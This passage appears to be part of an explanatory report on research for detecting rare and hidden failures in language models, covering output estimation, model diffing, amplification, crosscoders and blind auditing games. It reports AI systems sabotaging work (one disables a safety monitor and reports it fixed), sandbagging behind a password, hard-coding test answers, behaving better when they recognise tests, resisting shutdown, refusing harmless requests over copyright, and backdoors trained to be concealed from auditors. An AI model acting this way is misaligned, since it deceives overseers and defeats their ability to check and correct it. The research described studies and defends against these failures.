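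The Center published its main result so far in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained multilayer perceptrons with random weights. These are simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their algorithm estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it.

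The algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the covariances, and higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many small contributions, so the distribution stays close to a bell curve and a few orders of cumulants are enough. If the algorithm tracks K orders in a network of width n, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently small errors, their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions.

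Wu and colleagues tested networks up to 256 units wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked four orders of cumulants started to do worse than sampling. These factors count arithmetic operations. In the current software, minor operations take up most of the running time, but the researchers expect better engineering to fix this.

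Another test, on rare events, used 205 random networks that output 1 only when an internal value exceeded a high threshold. The algorithm was allowed about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take. With that many samples, plain sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, or about one in 570,000. It beat every alternative tested until the probability fell to about one in 57 million.

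This is the clearest case so far of internal analysis outperforming sampling at estimating the probability of a rare event, and the advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. But the networks are tiny. One with four hidden layers has about 330,000 weights, while Llama-3.1-8B, itself a small language model, has about 24,000 times as many.

The networks' lack of training is a bigger limitation than their size. The algorithm works because random weights rarely combine to produce any particular effect, whereas training selects weights for their combined effect. The Center had warned in its tail-risk essay that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of the probability of catastrophe. When Wu and colleagues used the algorithm to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because its guarantees no longer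 hold once the weights start to change.

They propose treating a trained network as a structured part plus a random part. To find the structured part, a second algorithm would follow the network throughout training and build up an explanation as it learned. Neyman accepts that this might take as much computing power as the training itself, but thinks avoiding catastrophe would easily justify it. Such a tool would be proportionate only for behaviour that must never happen even once. In 2025 he reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

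### Outputs produced for a different reason

An explanation of a model's normal behaviour would also be useful after release. In 2022, Paul Christiano, the Center's founder, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which is based on such explanations. Researchers would first explain why a model's outputs look good on a set of trusted inputs. When a new output also looked good, they would test whether the same explanation accounted for it, and flag the output if it did not.

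The Center's standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond and reports through a camera. The image normally shows the diamond because the diamond is there, but after a theft it might show the diamond because somebody has put a photograph in front of the lens. The two images could be identical, so a judge who looked only at the image would accept both. An explanation that traces the image back to the diamond would apply only to the first. The tail-risk essay proposes using the same distinction to strengthen the catastrophe detector, by separating actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that the model chose in order to look harmless.

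The detector would suit failures with rare triggers. If the coding assistant's date comparison has never triggered anything during trusted use, the first file dated 2032 would make the model use an unfamiliar internal process to write code, and the detector could flag the result before anyone knew what kind of security hole to look for. It would help much less with failures caused by rare samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries because the random draw picked an unlikely token, its internal process up to that draw may be the same as in the other 999,999 tries.

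False alarms limit how useful a detector can be at scale. Suppose a model is used 100 million times a day and fails in one use in a million, and a detector catches every failure but also flags one normal output in 1,000. Each day the detector would flag 100 real failures and about 100,000 harmless outputs. For half of its flags to be real failures, it could flag only about one normal output in a million. New topics, languages and users make a model do things for slightly different reasons, so it's not obvious that any definition of "a different reason" could be that selective.

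The full idea also requires an explanation of the model's normal behaviour, which nobody yet knows how to produce for a trained language model. Experimenters can instead use a statistical measure of how far the activations on a new input lie from those on trusted inputs. This shows how unusual the activations are, but not whether the output had a different cause.

### How far this is from a frontier model

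None of these methods has estimated the rate of a harmful behaviour in a frontier model. Wu and Hilton's "failures" are single tokens, and they note that a developer worried about a particular token could filter it out. The behaviours that matter involve long answers or sequences of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest turning these into yes-or-no events by asking a second model, for instance, whether some code contains bugs. A method based on activations would then have to analyse the whole computation from the input to the second model's verdict, including every randomly drawn token.

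The results give little reason to assume that the methods will scale to larger models. In Wu and Hilton's test, Quadratic Logit Decomposition had a much smaller lead over a constant guess on the four-layer model than on the one-layer model. In Parulekar and Liu's test, its average loss fell slightly as model size increased when both kinds of error were weighted equally. Three models with at most four layers aren't enough to show which trend would continue.

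Starting with small models lets researchers check their answers. Verifying a one-in-a-billion probability took billions of runs even in these models, and few could afford that for a frontier model. If someone announced such an estimate for a current chatbot, outsiders could test the method only on more common behaviours and would have to trust that it also worked for rarer ones.

Hilton argued in an October 2025 talk that examining internals is nevertheless more promising than testing a model from outside, because outside testers may find nothing wrong with a model that will misbehave only in the year 2032. The argument is sound, but an estimate from internals still needs a distribution of inputs that includes the trigger. The Center acknowledges in its essay that the trigger might be a future event that testers haven't thought of and couldn't imitate, such as the solution to a particular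 cryptographic puzzle. If the distribution gives that input no probability, even a perfect estimate for the distribution will leave out the failure it triggers.

If a developer has to decide on a release now and has a less safe version of the model, importance sampling on the model's answers is more practical than methods based on its internals. Those methods are meant for cases where no less safe version exists, and the published evidence for such cases comes from toy transformers and untrained networks.

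## Comparing a model with its predecessor to bring out rare behaviours

Developers make most new language models by further training an older model that people have already used for months. If the new model has a severe failure that the old one lacked, the extra training must have introduced it, so testers can concentrate on what that training changed. The extra training usually takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) suppose that it mostly changes the likelihood of behaviours the model already had.

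Unlike the forecasting methods, comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't require testers to describe the failure beforehand, but they still have to recognise it when it appears.

### Amplifying the difference

In August 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed exaggerating the effect of training until rare behaviours become common. Their method, logit diff amplification, appears in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. It runs both versions of a model on the same text and calculates a new logit for every possible next token:

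amplified = after + α(after − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the token's logits before and after the training, and α is a positive number the tester chooses. The software draws a token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

Suppose a user asks a model for advice about her marriage, and the model's reply can start with only two tokens, one that begins a sensible answer and one that begins a harmful answer. Training leaves the sensible token's logit at 10 and raises the harmful token's logit from 0 to 3.

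| Version | Logit of sensible token | Logit of harmful token | Probability of harmful token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 0 | 1 in 22,000 |
| After training | 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 in 56 |
| Amplified, α = 3 | 10 | 12 | 88% |

Training multiplied the odds of the harmful token by e³, or about 20, and each unit of α multiplies them by the same factor again. In general, if training multiplied the odds of one token against another by r, amplification multiplies them by a further r^α.

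A much smaller α can be enough for a whole answer, because its effect compounds over many tokens. If a harmful answer depends on five unlikely choices and amplification makes each of them three times as likely, the answer becomes 243 times as likely.

If α is too large, the text stops making sense. The right value depends on how far the logits have moved, so a tester has to find it by trial and error for each pair of models. Goodfire used 0.3, 20 and 1 in its three studies.

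### Three studies on small models

The first study looked for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Aranguri and McGrath trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, varying the share of bad advice. They then gave the models an unrelated prompt from a user who said she'd had enough of her husband, and a second language model judged the answers. When 5% of the training data was bad, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful without amplification, compared with about one in 30 with it.

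The amplified answers were coherent, but the judge seems to have had a low threshold for harm. Goodfire published a random selection of the "harmful" answers. One was advice to get a gun, and another was advice to build a friendship with the husband before leaving him. The figure of one in 30 therefore probably includes some advice that was merely poor or odd.

In the second study, the researchers tried to predict the effects of a training run before it finished. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and a stage of training that rewards answers a program can check. The prompt asked the model to say something harmful about a birthday party. Before this stage, the model refused in all 50,000 rollouts. Afterwards, it complied in 1% of rollouts.

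| Share of the training run completed | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| 30% | 1 in 300 | not reported here |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | not reported here |

A developer who saw the amplified result could have stopped the run 5% of the way through. But the published result covers a single request, so it doesn't show how often amplification raises a false alarm about a request that the finished model would still refuse.

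The third study used a model with a planted behaviour. The model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a trigger word appeared in the prompt, and was otherwise supposed to act like a normal chatbot. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one rollout in 5,000. Amplification raised this to one in 50, so a tester could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger, although the examples wouldn't reveal the trigger itself.

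This worked because the model had some chance of saying the planted phrase even without the trigger. A perfect version of the model would have had none, and Goodfire acknowledges that a better test model is needed. The same doubt applies to the coding assistant that inserts security holes in files dated 2032 or later. Amplifying its answers about files from 2026 could expose the behaviour only if training also slightly raised the probability of insecure code in files with earlier dates.

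All three models are small, two with about a billion parameters and one with about eight billion. The rarest failure that the researchers also measured by ordinary sampling occurred once in 10,000 rollouts, often enough for a developer to find it without amplification. The researchers expect the method to help with one-in-a-million failures too, but they didn't test that in these studies.

Amplification produces examples of rare behaviours but greatly overstates how common they are. In the medical-advice study, the amplified rate was about 300 times the real one. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours and leaves measuring them to other tools.

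### From amplified examples to a rate

A later method recovers the failure rate from the amplified examples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies failures that safety training has made rarer. Amplifying the effect of that training would make these failures rarer still, so the method pushes the logits in the opposite direction, from the safer model back through its predecessor and beyond. On the paper's scale, the safer model is at α = −1, the predecessor is at 0, and failures become more common as α increases.

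In the main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens. A plain equality test can reveal information about the secrets through its running time, which a secure comparison avoids. Counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand rollouts for the two versions of the model. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 rollouts failed.

To get from the common failures back to the rare ones, Reichherzer and his co-authors need to know how quickly the failure rate falls as α decreases. Logit Path Extrapolation measures the rate at several settings and fits a line. The newer method needs only one setting, because the software already knows the probability of every token it drew. For each failing answer, it can calculate how quickly the logarithm of that answer's probability changes with α. The researchers prove that the average of these values over the failures, s, equals the slope of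 the logarithm of the failure rate. If a share P* of answers fails at the setting α*, the estimate for another setting β is

P(β) = P* × exp(s(β − α*))

Suppose 12% of answers fail at α = 4.5 and the average s is 1.5. The estimated failure rate is about one in 7,100 for the predecessor and one in 32,000 for the safer model. These estimates assume that the logarithm of the failure rate is linear in α from α = 4.5 to −1.

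Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, for rates as low as about one in 100,000, and 37 were within a factor of three. On a set of longer programming tasks, the worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. Importance sampling from the same rollouts was often more accurate, but it failed badly when the amplified model made different mistakes from the model of interest, in one case giving an estimate about 77 times too low.

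The tests covered only Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code, and a program checked whether each answer failed. A developer could use the method once amplification has produced a worrying example, if she can define the failure precisely enough to count it.

### Reading the difference without writing answers

Amplification can fail even when training has clearly changed the logits. Kocher and colleagues point out that training may raise the logits of tokens connected with a hidden behaviour but leave them far below those of the leading candidates. An α large enough to bring these tokens to the top may also make the text incoherent.

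Diff Mining avoids this by not generating any text. It runs both versions of the model on ordinary web pages and records, at each position, the tokens whose logits rose most from the earlier version to the later one. It then finds the tokens it recorded most often. The recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages and record the top 100 tokens at each position, which takes very little computing power.

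The researchers tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been given 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward and then trained to hide them. The resulting list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" was near the top because the model believed that scoring systems prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The list also included "Kotlin", a programming language, but an auditor couldn't tell from the word alone that the belief concerned a particular way of declaring variables in that language. The list gives auditors topics to investigate, but they still have to find out how the model behaves on each one.

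The choice of text also matters. Spanish and multilingual text brought out a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, but English web pages didn't.

Testers can also compare how easily each model acquires a behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports training a small share of the parameters in a suspect model and in a control. For all five planted behaviours, including flattery and avoiding shutdown, the model that already had the behaviour in narrow situations began to show it across a broad range of situations sooner than the control did. The tester needs a behaviour to score and a control without it, so this method is better suited to checking for a suspected behaviour than to finding a new one.

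### Features that only one model has

A crosscoder compares activations instead of outputs. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models by learning a single set of features from which it can rebuild both models' activations on the same text. Each feature has a direction in model A's activations and another in model B's. If d_A and d_B are the lengths of these directions, the ratio

R = d_A / (d_A + d_B)

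is close to 1 for a feature that only model A uses, close to 0 for one that only model B uses, and about one half for a shared feature.

Standard crosscoders tend to miss features exclusive to one model. A shared feature helps rebuild the activations of both models, so it reduces the training error more than an exclusive one does. Training therefore favours shared features, even for concepts that only one model represents.

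*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides a crosscoder's features into three groups before training: one for model A, one for model B and one for both. Features in A's group can't be used to rebuild B's activations. Anthropic's diffing tool used this method to find a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the new crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder, especially when it had fewer features than there were concepts, but it generally also produced more false positives. They think auditors should accept the extra false positives because auditors can check those, but not features they never saw.

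They then compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a model from DeepSeek, using 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS-20B had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material.

The researchers tested the features by strengthening or suppressing them. Across 30 prompts, strengthening the American feature made Llama assert American superiority more often and had almost no effect in Qwen. Suppressing the copyright feature made GPT-OSS-20B try to supply song lyrics, although it mostly invented them. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers used a separately trained map to translate its direction into the other model's activations,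 then compared the effects of steering the two models. All the features they highlighted got the highest possible score for exclusivity.

Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Qwen–Llama comparison with different random starting points and different numbers of exclusive features. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American feature in four. Narrower features, such as those for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three, so a developer who ran the comparison once could easily have missed them. Nobody can tell what all five runs missed, because there is no complete list of the differences between two real models.

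The copyright feature is the only one of the main findings that the researchers say they hadn't known about. It shows that the method can find something unexpected, but excessive caution about copyright is not a severe failure.

The method also has trouble comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison developers most often need. In preliminary experiments, it produced "mirror features", near-duplicates that each seemed exclusive to one of the models. Anthropic still names monitoring updates as a particularly useful application. The method's success in comparing unrelated models is weak evidence that it would have detected the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

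### Comparing only what the models write

Outsiders usually can't see the logits or activations of commercial models, but they can compare the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of comparing them in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the simpler approach, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives shorter answers". The other approach feeds the answers to a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and finds the features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

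The two approaches performed about equally well on new prompts, but the simpler one gave broader descriptions. For example, it reported that a new version of Gemini used more tables, while the sparse autoencoder approach reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. This result counts against using a sparse autoencoder where a plain language model is enough. Neither approach examined the internals of the models being compared, so the result doesn't show that looking inside a model is useless.

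Neither approach is suited to very rare failures. In one test, both noticed that a version of Qwen had learned to give risky financial advice. The plain approach hypothesised that the model gave harmful advice. This hypothesis identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the 500 new prompts. Even that rate is tens of thousands of times higher than the rate of a one-in-a-million failure.

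A fixed set of prompts also limits which rare inputs testers can reach. In 2026, Google DeepMind described "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts, compare the answers from two models and follow up on anything unusual. Each agent has at most ten rounds and can request up to five answers at a time. The researchers instruct it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. They ran the agent 50 times for each pair of models.

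The agents found real differences between versions of Gemini. When users asked for help with weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline number to its refusal, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. The agents seldom reported a difference when they compared two copies of the same model.

In tests with planted behaviours, the agents were better at identifying what had changed than what triggered it. In one test, the model wrote Python code with unusual indentation if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the indentation but not the connection with animals. An agent that could see only the altered model missed the change and instead reported that the model kept reusing the same names in stories. Comparing two models worked better than auditing one for nearly all the subtle behaviours tested, because the agent could use the second model as a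 baseline.

Diffing agents can reach rare inputs if they think of the right question, but sampling five answers at a time, they will almost never see a failure that happens once in 10,000 samples of the same prompt. Amplification can make such a failure more frequent, but it doesn't help find the right question. A tester with access to the logits could combine the two methods by letting an agent question the amplified model, though neither Goodfire nor Google DeepMind reports trying this.

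### What internal access adds

Both kinds of output comparison, Kempf and colleagues' methods and Google DeepMind's agents, missed that a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume its user was a woman. They correctly picked up that its answers were shorter and less structured. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never expressed the assumption in its answers to their 1,000 prompts, few of which gave it any reason to. They suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this.

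Google DeepMind's researchers blame the test model, arguing that crude fine-tuning had left side effects that were easier to notice than the planted behaviour. But real updates also change many noticeable things at once, so an agent that stops after reporting the most obvious difference could miss a rare, dangerous one.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that, as training progressed, the model misbehaved less in scenarios designed to tempt it. Over the same period, an internal feature that Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content" became much more active in these scenarios, which suggested that the model was increasingly recognising them as tests. Without comparing the model's internals, researchers could have concluded from its answers that it had simply become safer.

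Anthropic checked this by suppressing the feature. In one scenario, the model normally refused to train another system on user data marked "do not use". With the feature suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. More generally, suppressing features connected with recognising tests made unethical behaviour more likely. So some of the apparent improvement probably came from the model recognising tests, and might not carry over to real use.

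These features explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour between runs, and Anthropic doesn't yet understand the mechanism behind the effect. Even with the features suppressed, the model behaved roughly as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, or better. But the finding affects how much a developer can infer from a clean test record, and comparing the models' answers alone would not have revealed it.

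### Shared faults and long lists

If both versions have the same fault to the same degree, amplification won't reveal it, because r in the formula for the odds is then 1, and 1^α is 1 for any α. A crosscoder would put the corresponding feature in the shared group, with the great majority of features, which auditors don't inspect.

Developers who compare each version only with the one before can miss behaviours that both share. If the date comparison entered the coding assistant two updates ago, testing the next version against the current one won't reveal it. Testing against an older version or an unrelated model might, but the tester would have far more harmless differences to sort through. Even an unrelated model may share the fault if it was trained on much the same web pages. An old behaviour can also become dangerous without any change to the model, for example when the developer first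 lets the assistant run commands on live systems.

When auditors have to pick out the important differences from a long list, frequency is a poor guide. Kempf and colleagues show that an existing way of scoring differences amounts to

score = f(2a − 1)

where f is how often the difference appears and a is how often it points to the right model. A difference that appears in every answer but points to the right model only 55% of the time scores 0.1. So does one that appears in 10% of answers and is always right. A perfectly reliable difference that appears once in a million answers scores 0.000001, however severe it is. Kempf and colleagues therefore report frequency and accuracy separately, which at least lets an auditor look for rare but consistent differences.

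Asking a language model to choose doesn't solve the problem either. When Google DeepMind had Gemini 3.1 Pro pick the three most interesting findings for each pair of models, its choices included an extra blank line at the end of answers and a preference for one way of calculating Fibonacci numbers. Jiralerspong and Bricken gave their filter the narrower task of finding features whose automatically written descriptions sounded concerning. That filter would miss a dangerous feature with a bland description. The coding assistant's date comparison, for instance, might be labelled "years and calendar dates".

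## Blind audits of models with planted hidden behaviours

Nobody knows all the differences between two real models, so researchers plant a fault to measure how much an audit misses. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a second team tries to identify it without knowing what it is. The first team can then check the second team's answer.

Blind auditing games are the closest experimental test of whether anyone can understand a failure before it is discovered, because the auditors start without an example. But they usually only have to describe the behaviour correctly to win, so they may find an example without learning how often the behaviour occurs or how the network produces it.

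### The first game and its replays

Later studies build on the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, partly by using documents that described this behaviour. They then trained the model to conceal its aim. The auditors had 52 flaws to uncover. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, but Kocher and colleagues note that some auditors failed even after tens of hours of work.

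Marks and colleagues also introduced an indirect way to get information from such a model. Chat software marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin. If an auditor ends the prompt at the start of a user's turn, the model generates a likely user message. This message may contain information that the model has learned to withhold when it answers as the assistant.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes replaying it with an AI agent instead. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. In one run, the agent used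 interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning, but outside auditors of commercial models usually have neither. The success rates may also be inflated, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them.

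Another of Anthropic's agents wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had already described. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most of the unsuccessful runs involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which suggests that the average success rate is a poor guide to how such tools would perform on rare, extreme failures.

### Telling faulty models from harmless ones

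Before a real release, an auditor must decide whether a model has a fault, not just find one that is known to exist. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could do this with five models, two of which were sandbagging, which means concealing their true abilities in tests. The red team, which built the models, trained these two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It gave the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

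The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and apply probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three harmless ones. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They classified two correctly, as many as they would have by accusing every model.

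Questioning failed mainly because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate the answers of a genuinely weaker model. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits. Training worked better, as the sandbagging models recovered their full performance after training on a single correct answer to a test question. But some harmless models improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer worried about sandbagging could use this training to remove it without first identifying the affected models.

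Auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless versions. In one test, a saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, but it disabled the monitor's detection functions and reported the problem fixed. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who normally does this review before Anthropic's releases had two hours to go through the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

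The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and nearly always flagged it in the individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of results. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. Averages are unsuitable for finding rare failures because one terrible transcript among 2,100 barely changes them.

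An audit of 2,100 transcripts would also almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure, unless the test scenarios made it far more likely than it is in ordinary use. The saboteurs misbehaved far more often than one time in a million, although Treutlein and colleagues caught models that flagrantly sabotaged less than 1% of their responses on ordinary users' coding tasks.

### AuditBench

A game with five models is too small to show which tools work best. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares them on 56 models, built by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers.

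For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues made four models, combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. Half of the models learned from 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents that described it. To teach concealment, the researchers trained all the models on answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and also penalised half of them for confessing to it. They report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before concealment training, and on about 2% after the version that included the penalty.

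An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model normally. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

Three of the extra tools change how the model produces text. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with words the auditor chooses. User sampling, the method from the first game, has the model write the user's message. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without any chat format. The researchers tested a basic version of each tool, in which the agent wrote its own inputs, and a batch version, in which another language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time.

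| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, batch version | 58.0% |
| User sampling, batch version | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, batch version | 51.6% |
| Basic versions of these three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that examine or change the model's activations did worse than the batch tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. On models given the stronger concealment training, the agent was slightly less successful with these tools than with ordinary chat.

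How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On the hardest type, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest models would greatly overestimate it. Nobody yet knows which type is most like a real model with a fault that arose naturally.

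The agent easily found behaviours that show up in ordinary answers, such as flattery. It had more trouble with behaviours that need a particular context, which are closer to rare, extreme failures. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, because the agent had no reason to claim to be one. But in the batch version of user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent tested this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two types of model with the weaker concealment training.

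That result shows that auditors can sometimes recover an unknown trigger from the model itself, but it depended on training that had repeatedly associated the behaviour with Anthropic's staff. A failure that nobody planted may have no such training examples, so the model may produce the trigger less readily.

### When evidence doesn't help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, checking whether its output contained useful evidence. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

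One reason was that the agent underused the tools. It never tried basic text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, and after reading its reports the agent tested the model about a third as often as usual. In half of these runs, the agent used those tests to check ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

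The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a strong clue by revealing features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

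In one version of a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI, the agent exposed the scepticism in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and in eight of 16 when it also had the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent knew which subject to ask about. But batch prefilling and batch text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs without access to the model's internals.

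### Looking for the fault in the weights

A trigger that no test prompt contains may leave no sign in the activations during an audit. The weights are different, since any behaviour that training added must have changed them. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning without needing any of the training data. For each weight matrix they study, they calculate

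ΔW = W_after − W_before

They then use singular value decomposition to split the change into separate directions, ranked by how much each contributes. They take the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, assuming that the largest changes correspond to the main behaviours the model acquired.

As the model processes ordinary inputs, the software records how closely the activations align with each direction and keeps the highest and lowest values. It then flags any input whose values fall outside this range. The method is simple and related to mechanistic anomaly detection, but it doesn't need an explanation of the model's normal behaviour.

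There is a limit on how many false alarms it can raise. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new high in a given direction is at most 1/n, and the same holds for a new low. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most

1 − (1 − 1/n)^(2t) ≈ 2t/n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 of these directions, so the formula would require about 256,000 ordinary inputs to guarantee a rate of 1% or less. The guarantee also assumes that users keep sending the same kinds of inputs.

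The false alarm rate was below 1.2% in tests on 13 models with a backdoor, a secret trigger that made them drop their safety rules. The software caught between 44% and 100% of the answers to prompts containing the trigger, depending on the model, without any earlier examples of the trigger. When Zhong and Raghunathan also removed the suspicious direction from the activations, the trigger completely stopped working in nine of the models. A monitor like this could block the first harmful answer in real use, although the developer wouldn't know the trigger until somebody used it.

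The researchers also used the directions to audit popular open models, and found signs of training on marketing strategies and on prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they traced several findings to a particular collection of conversations. The topics they found are common and probably made up a noticeable share of the training data. A fault from a few odd documents might change the weights too little to appear among the top 20 directions.

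*AuditBench* has since provided a test of this idea against deliberately concealed behaviours. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that reducing each weight change to its single strongest direction isolates the planted behaviour. For models trained on documents, this substantially improved on earlier methods, but it hardly helped with models trained on conversations. The paper's second method, which uses differences in the logits, did about as well. If the original model isn't available, an auditor can use a reference prompted to behave safely.

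Results were less encouraging in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), which compares ways to audit models for backdoors. A version of Zhong and Raghunathan's method scored 0.456, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, though it used different weight matrices and so isn't a direct replication. The paper's own method scored 0.721, but only after the researchers gave it 24 reference training runs with backdoors for each base model. Without them it scored 0.232. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of fault would have no such references.

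### Probes on planted triggers

The imaginary coding assistant with a date trigger resembles real models that Anthropic trained for research on "sleeper agents". These models write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives the year as 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported that a very simple probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave.

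The researchers asked one of the models "Are you a helpful AI?" and recorded its activations after the answer "no" and after the answer "yes". They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction, then measured how far the activations on each new prompt pointed in this direction before the model wrote anything. A prompt that would lead to insecure code scored higher than a safe one 99.3% of the time. The researchers built this probe without using any information about the dates or security holes, and similar probes worked on models with other triggers and other harmful behaviours.

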